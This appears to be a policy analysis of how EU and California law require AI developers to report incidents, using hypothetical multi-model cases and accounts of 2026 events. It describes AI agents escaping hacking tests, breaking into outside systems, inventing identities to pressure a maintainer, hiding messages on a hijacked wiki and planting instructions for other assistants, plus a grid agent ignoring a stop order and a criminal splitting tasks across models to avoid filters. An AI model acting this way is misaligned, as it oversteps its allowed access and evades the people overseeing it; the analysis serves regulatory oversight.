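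Each agent was a cause of the blackout, because the price would have stopped climbing if either had behaved differently. But both agents worked as designed, like the pharmacy's and the wholesaler's agents in the insulin example. Neither developer has to report if "incident or malfunctioning" is read narrowly, but both do if it is read broadly enough to include the unplanned price spiral itself.

The broader reading is more convincing. According to the Commission's draft, EU laws generally define incidents by their actual or potential consequences. The Code requires a developer to ask whether its model's involvement led to the harm, not whether the model failed.

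The two developers would probably learn of their models' involvement at very different times. Suppose the software firm that built the grid agent examines its logs and calls the grid model's developer on 14 November. That developer's initial report is due two days later, on 16 November. The trader has no obvious reason to investigate, because its agent made a profit. It may prefer to keep quiet, because holding back power to raise the price can break market rules. If the energy regulator traces the missing power and informs the trading model's developer on 20 February, that developer's report is due on 22 February, 14 weeks after the first. The two-day period for this second report never starts if the regulator doesn't ask what software the trader used.

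Under Article 73, only the firm that built the grid agent could have to report, because energy trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission's draft would exempt even this firm, because it limits reports about AI in electricity supply to breaches of fundamental rights. Under the narrower reading of the exemption, which is closer to the Act's wording, the firm would have two days to report. With so little time, it would probably rely on the draft and not report.

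The grid operator would still have to report the blackout under the two EU directives that the Commission cites. One requires a notification within 24 hours, and the other requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The draft gives an example of a rights breach in which a system rations electricity by a proxy for household income and so keeps cutting off poorer areas. If the grid agent had done this, the firm that built it would have to report under either reading.

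In California, neither developer has to report, regardless of what it knows, because the damage is less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold, nobody was injured, and neither agent deceived its developer.

### The same blackout with 60 deaths

Now suppose the power fails during a cold spell, and 60 people die because their heating or medical equipment stops working. The deaths change little in the EU. The two-day limit for reporting the disruption is already shorter than the ten-day limit for reporting a death. The firm that built the grid agent would still have no duty to report under the Commission's draft, because the exemption depends on the sector, not the number of deaths.

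Under SB 53, the death toll passes the threshold of 50 people, but the blackout counts as a catastrophic risk that has come about only if a frontier model also behaved in one of the ways the definition lists. Holding back power may break market rules, but it is not on that list.

The other possible ground for reporting in California is "loss of control", for which one injury is enough. Whether developers must report there may therefore depend on whether anyone was injured, rather than on whether more than 50 people died. "Loss of control" is undefined and can be read in two ways.

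On a narrow reading, people lose control of a model only when it escapes or resists them. The Legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give this some support because they list loss of control beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as a source of catastrophic risk. On a broad reading, people lose control whenever they cannot steer a model in time to prevent harm. The wording gives this some support too. The drafters wrote "evading the control" in the definition of catastrophic risk but chose a different phrase here, which suggests that people can lose control of a model without the model evading it.

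Whether either developer has to report may depend on what the grid operator's engineers did. If they watched the price climb, trusted the agent and never tried to stop it, probably neither developer has to report, even though 60 people died. If they ordered the agent to stop and it carried on, the grid model's developer must report under either reading. Its 15 days would most sensibly run from 14 November, when it learned that its model was involved, so the report would be due on 29 November. If lives were still in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

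If the grid agent did ignore the order, the trading model's developer would have to decide whether the incident also "pertains to" its own model, which followed its user's instructions throughout. It probably does, because the trading model helped cause the same deaths. But the developer could argue that the critical safety incident was the grid agent's failure to stop when ordered, in which the trading model played no part.

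The grid model's developer might report as a precaution, even if its lawyers preferred the narrow reading, because a report to OES is short and not open to the public. The trading model's developer could hardly do the same before February, when it first learns that its model was involved.

### An intrusion divided among three models

A criminal wants to steal records from a company that runs payroll for 300 employers. To avoid attention, the criminal splits the preparation into small tasks and divides them among three developers' models. Each task looks like ordinary office or programming work, and none reveals the target. The criminal then combines the results without AI and steals the bank details and sick-leave records of two million people. The company loses €6 million, but nobody is injured.

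The largest of the three models took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so both laws cover it. The mid-sized model took 4 × 10^25, which is enough for the EU law but not for California's. The smallest took 10^24 and falls below both thresholds. The criminal downloaded it for free and ran it on a home computer.

For the two developers that have signed the Code, the harm is covered, because the Code lists cyberattacks, with a five-day limit for reporting them. For a developer outside the Code, the closest of the Act's own four harms is a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, in this case data protection. The theft of two million people's bank and health records is surely serious enough. But the European Commission's examples of such breaches all concern a system's own decisions, such as rejecting loan applicants from certain neighbourhoods, rather than crimes that a model made easier.

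Whether the models contributed enough is less certain. The criminal could have done each task with a different model, or by hand in a few more hours. On one reading of the Commission's but-for test, no model caused the theft, because it would have happened anyway. On another reading, each model caused it, because the test refers to the harm "in its concrete form", and the theft would have happened later or differently if any one of the models had been unavailable.

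The second reading seems better, because criminals nearly always have another tool available, and the first reading would excuse the developer whenever they did. The Commission wrote this test for Article 73, but the AI Office could well use it for Article 55 too. The draft's exclusion for wrong and unexpected use of a system would make little sense there, because the Code expressly includes cyberattacks, most of which involve misuse.

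So the developers of the two larger models must report if they learn of their part. Their filters flagged nothing. Eight weeks after the theft, the police seize the criminal's laptop and find an account with the largest model's developer. The police call the developer on 1 December, and its initial report is due on 6 December.

The criminal had used the mid-sized model through a reseller, under a false name, and the police find no trace of that use. The model's developer reads about the arrest but cannot tell the criminal's requests from those of honest customers, so its five-day reporting deadline never starts running. If the police had not found the laptop, neither developer would have reported.

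The Code addresses part of this problem. One of its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's text, warns that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of an incident, so signatories promise to keep track of it before anything goes wrong. This helps a developer investigate once somebody has told it where to look, but it doesn't make an ordinary request look suspicious.

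In California, none of the three developers has to report, and this would probably be true even if the theft had cost $2 billion. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if a frontier model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and here a person directed every step. The models' help to that person does not count either, because it had nothing to do with weapons. OES could argue that a criminal's oversight isn't "meaningful" because it doesn't make the attack any safer, but that is a strained reading. Developers may therefore have less to report when a criminal closely directs their models than when the criminal lets an agent run freely.

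It is less clear whether anyone had to report the real hack of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents apparently attacked without being told to. Arnold and Llerena concluded that California's law arguably did not require a report, and OES later took the same view. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the hack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI knew that its agents had carried out the hack, whereas in the payroll theft the mid-sized model's developer has a duty to report in principle but no way to discover that it does.

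### Wrong advice from a merged model

A software firm merges two open models and sells the result to a clinic as a tool that suggests doses. One comes from the developer that trained their shared base, using 3 × 10^25 operations. The other comes from a company that trained the same base further on medical texts, using another 1.2 × 10^25. The tool suggests ten times the safe dose of a common drug. A doctor follows the advice, and the patient's kidneys fail. The patient spends three weeks in hospital.

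This is serious harm to health, and the doctor's involvement makes the causal link indirect but does not break it. Article 55 covers the base model's developer. It probably also covers the medical model's developer, because the further training used 40% of the base model's compute, which is above the one-third threshold.

Both original providers must report if they remain responsible after a merge, and otherwise neither must. Whether they remain responsible is unsettled, but the more likely reading is that they do.

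There would be less doubt if the base model's developer had done the merge itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, any later development by a provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, so the developer could not describe the merged model as somebody else's.

In practice, neither developer would know about the injury. The tool runs on the clinic's own computer, so neither has a log. The clinic knows about the injury and the name of the tool. The software firm learns of the injury from the clinic and knows which models it merged, but it has no duty to tell their developers, so the developers' 15 days to report never start. If a journalist named the base model in an article on 1 March and its developer read it that day, its report would be due on 16 March. The medical model's developer would still not know that its model was involved unless the article named that model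 too.

The software firm knows enough to report the injury but probably has no duty to do so under the AI Act. A tool that suggests doses is probably a medical device, and Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The firm would instead report the injury under the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

Article 55 would apply to the firm only if merging made it the provider of the new model. It would be the provider under the less likely reading of the one-third rule, which counts the medical model's extra training as part of the modification. Here, that reading would at least give the reporting duty to the one company that knows about both the injury and the merge.

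In California, nobody has to report. The two rounds of training add up to 4.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold for a frontier model. Even if both models were frontier models, a wrong dose would probably not be a critical safety incident, because it involves no stolen weights, no deception of a developer and no obvious loss of control.

### No duty or no knowledge?

When a regulator receives no report, the developers may have had no duty to report, or they may have had one without knowing it. We can separate these explanations by supposing that every developer has the complete file on the incident. If a developer would then have to report, it didn't do so because it lacked information; otherwise, it didn't report because the law didn't require it to.

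With the complete file, the developers in California would still not have to report the €40 million blackout or the payroll theft. In the EU, the trading model's developer would have to report within two days, and the mid-sized model's developer within five. The AI Office receives no report about the clinic, however the law treats merged models. If the original developers remain responsible for the merged model, they don't report because they don't know about the incident, and if they are no longer responsible, they have no duty to report it.

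The two problems need different remedies. Even if California lowered its thresholds, it would still receive no report from a developer that never learned of the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains this dependence with three layers: the data that somebody can see, the definitions of incidents and harms, and the thresholds that trigger a report. The paper tests its own reporting criteria on ten incidents and concludes that gaps in the data or the definitions carry through to the thresholds.

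One of their remedies is to require reports of a few especially dangerous events, such as theft of a model's weights, before anyone has confirmed harm, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. This would help when a developer sees the dangerous event but not its consequences. It would not help with the payroll theft, because no developer saw anything dangerous, or with the clinic, because the developers saw nothing.

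Gomez and colleagues also criticise both laws for assessing each incident separately. If the clinic's tool had made 200 patients mildly ill and none seriously, no single case would count as serious harm to health. The EU's rules for financial firms, by contrast, require them to assess computer failures with the same root cause together.

In California, a developer may also know too little about an incident to tell whether it has to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that developers often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed greater risk without the information that a report should produce. The grid model's developer would have a similar problem after 60 deaths, because it would first have to find out whether the engineers had tried to stop the agent. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it does not expressly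 require them to investigate every suspicion.

### Who must report, and who probably would

The answers below follow the readings that seem more likely. The EU answers are based on Article 55 for the models' developers and mainly on Article 73 for the firms that built the products.

| Incident and company | Must report in the EU? | Probably would? | Must report in California? | Probably would? | Reason for silence or delay |
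|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout without deaths: grid model's developer | Yes | Yes | No | No | California: no duty |
| Blackout without deaths: trading model's developer | Yes | Months later or never | No | No | EU: no knowledge. California: no duty |
| Blackout with 60 deaths: grid model's developer | Yes | Yes | Only if people lost control of its model | Perhaps, as a precaution | California: unclear duty |
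| Blackout with 60 deaths: trading model's developer | Yes | Months later or never | Probably, if the grid agent ignored an order to stop | Months later or never | EU: no knowledge. California: unclear duty and no knowledge |
| Either blackout: firm that built the grid agent | Unclear | No | No | No | EU: unclear duty. California: no duty |
| Payroll theft: largest model's developer | Yes | Yes, once the police call | No | No | California: no duty |
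| Payroll theft: mid-sized model's developer | Yes | No | No | No | EU: no knowledge. California: no duty |
| Payroll theft: smallest model's developer | No | No | No | No | No duty under either law |
| Clinic: developers of the two original models | Probably | No | No | No | EU: no knowledge. California: no duty |
| Clinic: firm that merged the models | Probably not | No | No | No | No duty under either law |

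## Who reported the real incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, agents attacked or took over outside computer systems, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI formally reported one incident, in which its agents occupied a German wiki, to the European Commission. No other formal report under either law is publicly known, including any to OES. In the other cases, the developers and testers told the victims, some officials and eventually the public.

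### Nineteen actions in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with agents built on seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of their 43 runs, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of their 35 runs.

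In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. But a diagram from AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, shows that a suspicious user tested the code in an isolated environment and that the agent then briefly had access to that environment.

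It is unclear whether this was a multi-provider incident. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used its accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately leaked its account details for this purpose. AISI's summary does not identify the later agents' models. If a GPT-5.6 Sol agent was among those that used the accounts, two developers' models contributed to one chain of events. If the later agents were all Mythos 5 agents, the test produced separate incidents for two developers, with the same witness.

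AISI was unusually well placed to report what happened, because it held the transcripts of every run, whichever company had made the model. Its security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI briefed the authorities, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the same day, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. It later told GitHub, the code-hosting site the agents had used, and published its findings on 4 August. OpenAI published its own account that day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

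The evaluator informed the authorities, but the only authority named is a cybersecurity agency, not an AI regulator. Neither developer is publicly known to have reported these actions to the AI Office or OES.

Probably neither had to report the incident. A failed attack is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code of Practice. SB 53 did not apply because nobody was injured and the agent deceived a stranger, not its developer. AISI has no reporting duty under either law because it only tests the models.

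The attack was a near miss, and such events often fall outside reporting rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers the EU, lists the lack of a duty to report near misses among the gaps it identifies.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The next three cases each involve only one developer's models, so reporting should have been easier. The developer could in principle see everything its models had done and did not have to wonder whether a competitor would report.

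In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The dates below come from that post and the technical report OpenAI released with it.

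| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused, and took the affected service offline |
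| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate again |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew about the harm but not whose model had caused it. OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them to the harm.

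If the Code's five-day limit applied, it ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement, and expired on 25 July. An outsider cannot easily check whether OpenAI should have made the connection sooner. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. But the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew and when, according to Mission Local, though a regulator checking the deadline would have to do so.

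In Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI must therefore have informed the Commission by 21 July, about a day after it found the connection. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

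The briefing may not count as an incident report, though. The official said the companies would send more information, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave the AI Office all the items the Code lists. If the briefing did count as the initial report, it was well within the time limit.

The attack fits the Code's cybersecurity category because the agents obtained production credentials and some private data. It is disputed whether the duty to report covers a model that is being tested. In California, OES saw no duty to report, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED pointed to the law's exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to the rule on deception. The attack also caused no known injury and no loss near $1 billion.

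### Anthropic's models at three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day, they had found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

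The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most damaging incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems before the hosting site removed it.

The earliest incidents happened in April, so up to three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but did not look for this problem until a competitor described a similar one. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

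Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 29 July, the day before it announced them publicly. The Commission official said that Anthropic had briefed the Commission before the announcement but did not say when, so the briefing could have been on time or slightly late. Anthropic does not name any regulator in its own account.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were attacking a simulation. That diagnosis may be fair, but it would be a weak reason not to report the incidents, because the Code's test does not depend on fault.

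California's law did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that Meta also disclosed similar breakouts around the same time. KQED cautioned that silence from other developers, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, did not prove that their models had caused no incidents.

### The German wiki

The case with the clearest official report had the least obvious harm. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about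 it weeks before they commented publicly.

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when the Commission had received it. If the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied and OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, a report filed only after the public confirmation would have been late. A report filed in August might have been on time.

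It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Taking over somebody else's website could count as a cybersecurity breach, but it is debatable whether the breach was serious. OpenAI may have filed as a precaution, particularly since the Commission had gained the power to fine developers on 2 August. A filing by itself does not show that the company or the Commission thought the incident met the legal definition.

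Neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office caught the agents, which The Next Web pointed to as a weakness of a system that relies on the provider to notice first. The weakness is greater when an incident involves several developers. If agents from two companies had shared the wiki, the researchers might have recognised only one company's agents, and the other company might have had no reason to check its records.

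### The Commission's inquiries

After the July briefings, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the hacks. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that providers of the most advanced models had received such requests, but she did not name the providers. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the providers monitor the use of their models.

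Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. It said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of annual sales.

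These inquiries do not show that either company failed to report. The Commission may be more interested in how the companies contain their models than in when they told it about an escape.

### Does the EU duty cover tests?

Constantin reported that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers all of this testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

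OpenAI can reasonably argue that the exemption covers the research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 begin only once a provider places a model on the market. On this reading, a developer might have to report an attack by a released model but not the same attack by a more capable model it had not released.

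The argument does not settle the whole case, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI did not describe that model as an unreleased prototype. Likewise, only one of Anthropic's three models was an internal research model. If the other two were on the EU market when the tests took place, the exemption for testing "before" release would not apply to them. Anthropic does not say whether each test took place before or after the model's release.

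The exemption might also not apply because it has an exception for real-world testing, and the agents attacked real companies. But the drafters probably meant that exception to cover planned trials, not an escape from a test that was supposed to be sealed. AISI's test fits the exception somewhat better because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, though the task was still to attack a simulated network.

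According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The investigations could then end with the Commission fining a company for assessing or containing its models badly, without deciding whether the company had to report the hack.

Evaluators such as AISI run competing companies' agents side by side and keep complete records of all of them, which almost nobody does in ordinary use. If the exemption covers their tests, no developer has to report the multi-developer incidents that would be easiest to reconstruct.

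### What is known of filings in California

A legislative committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face hack on 10 August, seven months after SB 53 took effect. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed.

No filings with OES are publicly known, either because it has received none or because it has kept them confidential, as the law allows. None of the publicly known cases seems to have required a filing. OES's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, may show whether developers have reported anything else.

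OES could also learn about tests from developers' risk summaries. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large frontier developers must send the office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. OpenAI could have mentioned the research model's behaviour in such a summary even though it did not have to report the hack. But these summaries are confidential and each covers one company's own models, so they would be a poor way to discover that two companies had the same problem.

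### When two developers share a tester

Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar problem and shared a supplier, Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident with OpenAI's models. OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August, along with its account of the AISI test.

Both developers described the same two mistakes. The test environment had internet access it should not have had, and the fictional company the models were told to attack had the name of a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's staff had believed the name matched no real organisation. Both developers may well have been describing the same test, and Anthropic's review probably helped uncover OpenAI's incident.

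If so, two developers' models went after the same real target because of one mistake by a third company. The models did not interact, so this was closer to two incidents with a common cause than to one shared incident. That distinction matters less to a regulator than it may seem, because two separate reports would make the intrusions look unrelated even though a single correction to the test would have prevented both.

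Only Irregular was in a position to see the connection from the start. Neither law requires it to report, but it passed the information on as part of a commercial relationship. The Commission might also have learned of the connection through its questions about external evaluation.

### When one attack uses several companies' tools

The AISI test came close to another kind of multi-provider incident. Mythos 5 agents tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. None of the serious attempts worked. If one had worked on an assistant built on another company's model, that model would have carried out instructions written by Anthropic's model. AISI had the Mythos 5 agent's transcript and could have told Anthropic at once, but the other developer would have seen only an ordinary customer's assistant running a command.

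In August 2025, human attackers used several companies' AI assistants in one campaign by inserting malicious code into Nx, a widely used programming tool. The code looked for coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on each victim's computer and instructed any it found to search for files worth stealing. The campaign involved three companies' assistants, though an attack on a computer with only one installed involved only that company's tool. These facts don't establish how many developers' models were involved, because one company's assistant can run on another company's model.

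Probably no developer had to report the Nx attack, because SB 53 was not yet in force and the EU duty did not yet bind developers of models already on the market. If the same attack happened today with newer models, each developer of a systemic-risk model would have to decide whether its assistant's part in the theft was a serious cybersecurity breach. Each would have records of the requests from its own customers' computers, but only people who had examined the malicious code would see the full campaign.

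## What does the combined record show?

If every developer whose assistant took part in an attack like the one on Nx reported it, the AI Office would know more about the attack than any one of them. But it could not count the reports to find out how many such attacks had happened, because some would be reported several times and others not at all. The duplicates and omissions can offset each other in the total, which makes both harder to notice.

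### A total that looks nearly right

Suppose 100 serious events happen in a year, each involving three developers' models, and each developer independently reports an event with a probability of 0.3. On average, the regulator receives 100 × 3 × 0.3 = 90 reports. If it counts every report as a separate event, its count is only 10% too low.

The chance that none of the three developers reports an event is 0.7³, or 0.343. So on average, 65.7 events appear in the record and 34.3 are missing.

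| Developers that report the event | Events | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 0 |
| One | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Two | 18.9 | 37.8 |
| Three | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The record contains 24.3 duplicate reports, which offset most of the missing events in the total. If the reporting probability were one in three, the regulator would on average receive 100 reports, the same as the true number of events, but 29.6 events would still be missing.

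A regulator that has only the total number of reports also cannot tell how many events they cover. If the three developers learn of events only from the same newspaper, so that either all of them report an event or none does, 90 reports cover 30 events. If no two developers report the same event, 90 reports cover 90 events.

The combined record also cannot show whether a rise in reports comes from more harm or better detection. If improved monitoring raised each developer's probability of reporting from 0.3 to 0.5, the average number of reports would rise from 90 to 150, even though the number of events had not changed.

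### What linked reports would add

If the regulator knew which reports described the same event, it could remove the duplicates and estimate how many events went unreported. Suppose models from developers A and B are both involved in every event in some group. A reports 40 of the events and B reports 30, including 12 that A also reports. Together they file 70 reports, covering 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct events.

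Developer A reported 12 of B's 30 events, or 40%. If A also reported 40% of all the events, its 40 reports imply a total of 100:

estimated events = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

On this estimate, 42 events are missing from both developers' reports. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate an animal population from the share of marked animals in a second catch. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies similar reasoning to deaths at sea. It uses data on which reporting systems recorded each known incident to estimate how many incidents no system recorded.

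The number of distinct events and the estimated total both depend on the overlap of 12. Without an event identifier, a shared label for reports on the same event, the regulator would know only that the overlap is between 0 and 30. The number of distinct events could then be anything from 40 to 70, and the estimated total could be anything from 40 up, with no upper limit.

Staff could try to match the reports by date and description, but a few mistakes would change the estimate substantially. If they recognised only eight of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 150. If they found all 12 but also made three false matches, it would fall to 80. Even with perfect matching, chance alone would give a 95% range of about 65 to 130 events, using a standard approximation.

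The formula also assumes that both developers' models took part in every event. Real reports will include many incidents with only one developer's model. Suppose that A reports another 40 such incidents and B another 30. If the regulator put all the reports into the formula, it would get 80 × 60 / 12 = 400, four times the number of shared events. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know which reports concern shared events, and neither California's form nor the EU Code's list of required information includes this. The OECD's proposed reporting framework includes a question on whether an incident involved several interacting systems, according to Sidhu and colleagues, while the European Commission's template focuses on identifying one specific product.

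### When one report makes another more likely

Capture–recapture assumes that A and B report independently, meaning that B is just as likely to report an event that A reported as one that A did not. The estimate is too low if B is more likely to report the events that A reported, because the overlap is then too large, and too high if B is less likely to report them.

Developers' reports will probably overlap too much, because a call from the police or news coverage of a death can alert both developers. In the example below, half of the 100 events are in the news, and both developers report those more often than the others.

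| Events | True number | A reports | B reports | Both report | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| Not in the news | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| All events together | 100 | 40 | 30 | 16 | 75 |

When the regulator analyses all the events together, it misses a quarter of them. It gets the right total if it estimates each group separately and adds the two estimates, as the migration study does with its groups of incidents. But the second estimate depends on a single match, and one more match would cut it from 50 to 25.

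The estimate could also be too high. If B often didn't report because it knew that A already had, the overlap might fall from 12 to 6, and the estimate would double to 200. If the companies always agreed that only one of them would report, there would be no overlap, and the estimate couldn't be calculated.

Statistical adjustment cannot account for events that neither developer could discover. One example is the man who consulted three chatbots at home and ended up in hospital, since only he saw all three conversations. The estimate is therefore usually best treated as a minimum for shared events, provided the regulator has matched the reports correctly and excluded incidents involving only one developer's model.

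The method also needs dozens of reports, but the public knows of only one formal report under the EU rules and none in California. For now, linking reports would mainly help reconstruct individual events. The estimates would become useful only if reporting became much more common.

### One report for several incidents

The EU Code of Practice also allows one report to cover several incidents. Under the last paragraph of Measure 9.3, in the Future of Life Institute's text, a signatory may add "multiple similar serious incidents" to its report on the first one if they occur "within the reporting timelines", but it must still meet the deadlines for the first incident.

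Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that criminals have used its model to break into a hospital's network. Its initial report is due on 6 March. On 3 and 4 March, it learns of similar break-ins at two other hospitals and includes all three in one report. A second developer, whose model the criminals also used, learns of the three break-ins a month apart and reports each separately. The AI Office then has four reports on three break-ins, and the first developer's report covers the same break-ins as the second developer's three reports.

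The Code's glossary defines a "similar model" but not a similar incident, so "similar" could refer to the same technical failure, the same kind of harm or the same attacker. It is also unclear whether the "reporting timelines" cover only the few days before the initial report is due or the whole period up to the final report. If they cover the whole period, a developer that took six months to resolve the first incident could add six months of similar incidents to the same file.

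Grouping incidents into one report can distort trends. A developer with 60 incidents a year might report them separately in the first year and in groups of three in the second. Its reports would fall from 60 to 20 with no improvement in safety. The AI Office could correct for this by counting the incidents in each report, but the Code does not require reports to state that number.

Grouping also has advantages, because it saves paperwork and puts incidents that may have the same cause side by side. But a signatory can group only the incidents it knows about, so reports of a failure that affects several developers' models would still arrive separately.

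### California's first yearly summary

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must produce a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The first one should be the clearest public test of what a regulator can learn from combined reports, but it does not exist yet. The state's register of official reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing and gives 1 January 2027 as the due date.

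The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents OES reviewed since its previous summary, according to the text on Counsel Stack. OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security. It sends the summary to the Legislature and the Governor. CalMatters (2025) expected the summary to reveal something about how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but noted that the anonymity would hide which models were responsible.

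OES could keep its summary anonymous and still reveal that some reports were about the same event. It could write, for example, that it had reviewed 12 reports on nine incidents, two of which involved more than one developer. The wording of the law favours this, because the summary is about incidents rather than reports. But OES doesn't have to include such figures, and it might leave them out for fear that readers could guess the companies, since so few are large enough to be covered.

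Cal OES would first have to recognize that two developers' reports describe the same incident, using little more than a date and a short description. The developers might give different dates, especially if the incident lasted for weeks. A hospital's report naming both companies could confirm the match, but Cal OES need not review that report, and the summary covers only what the office has reviewed.

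Yearly summaries can also cause an event to be counted twice. One developer might report an incident in November 2027, and a second developer might report it in February 2028, after the police call. If OES treats the reports separately, the event will appear in two summaries, and anyone who adds up the yearly totals will count it twice.

The first summary may well contain no incidents. That could mean that none happened, that developers failed to discover the ones that did, or that developers decided they did not qualify. Capture–recapture could not show which explanation is right, because there would be no reports to compare.

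OES still has time to decide what its summaries will contain. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), how California sorts and prioritises incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. A count of shared incidents would be easiest to introduce now, because later summaries could then use the same method.

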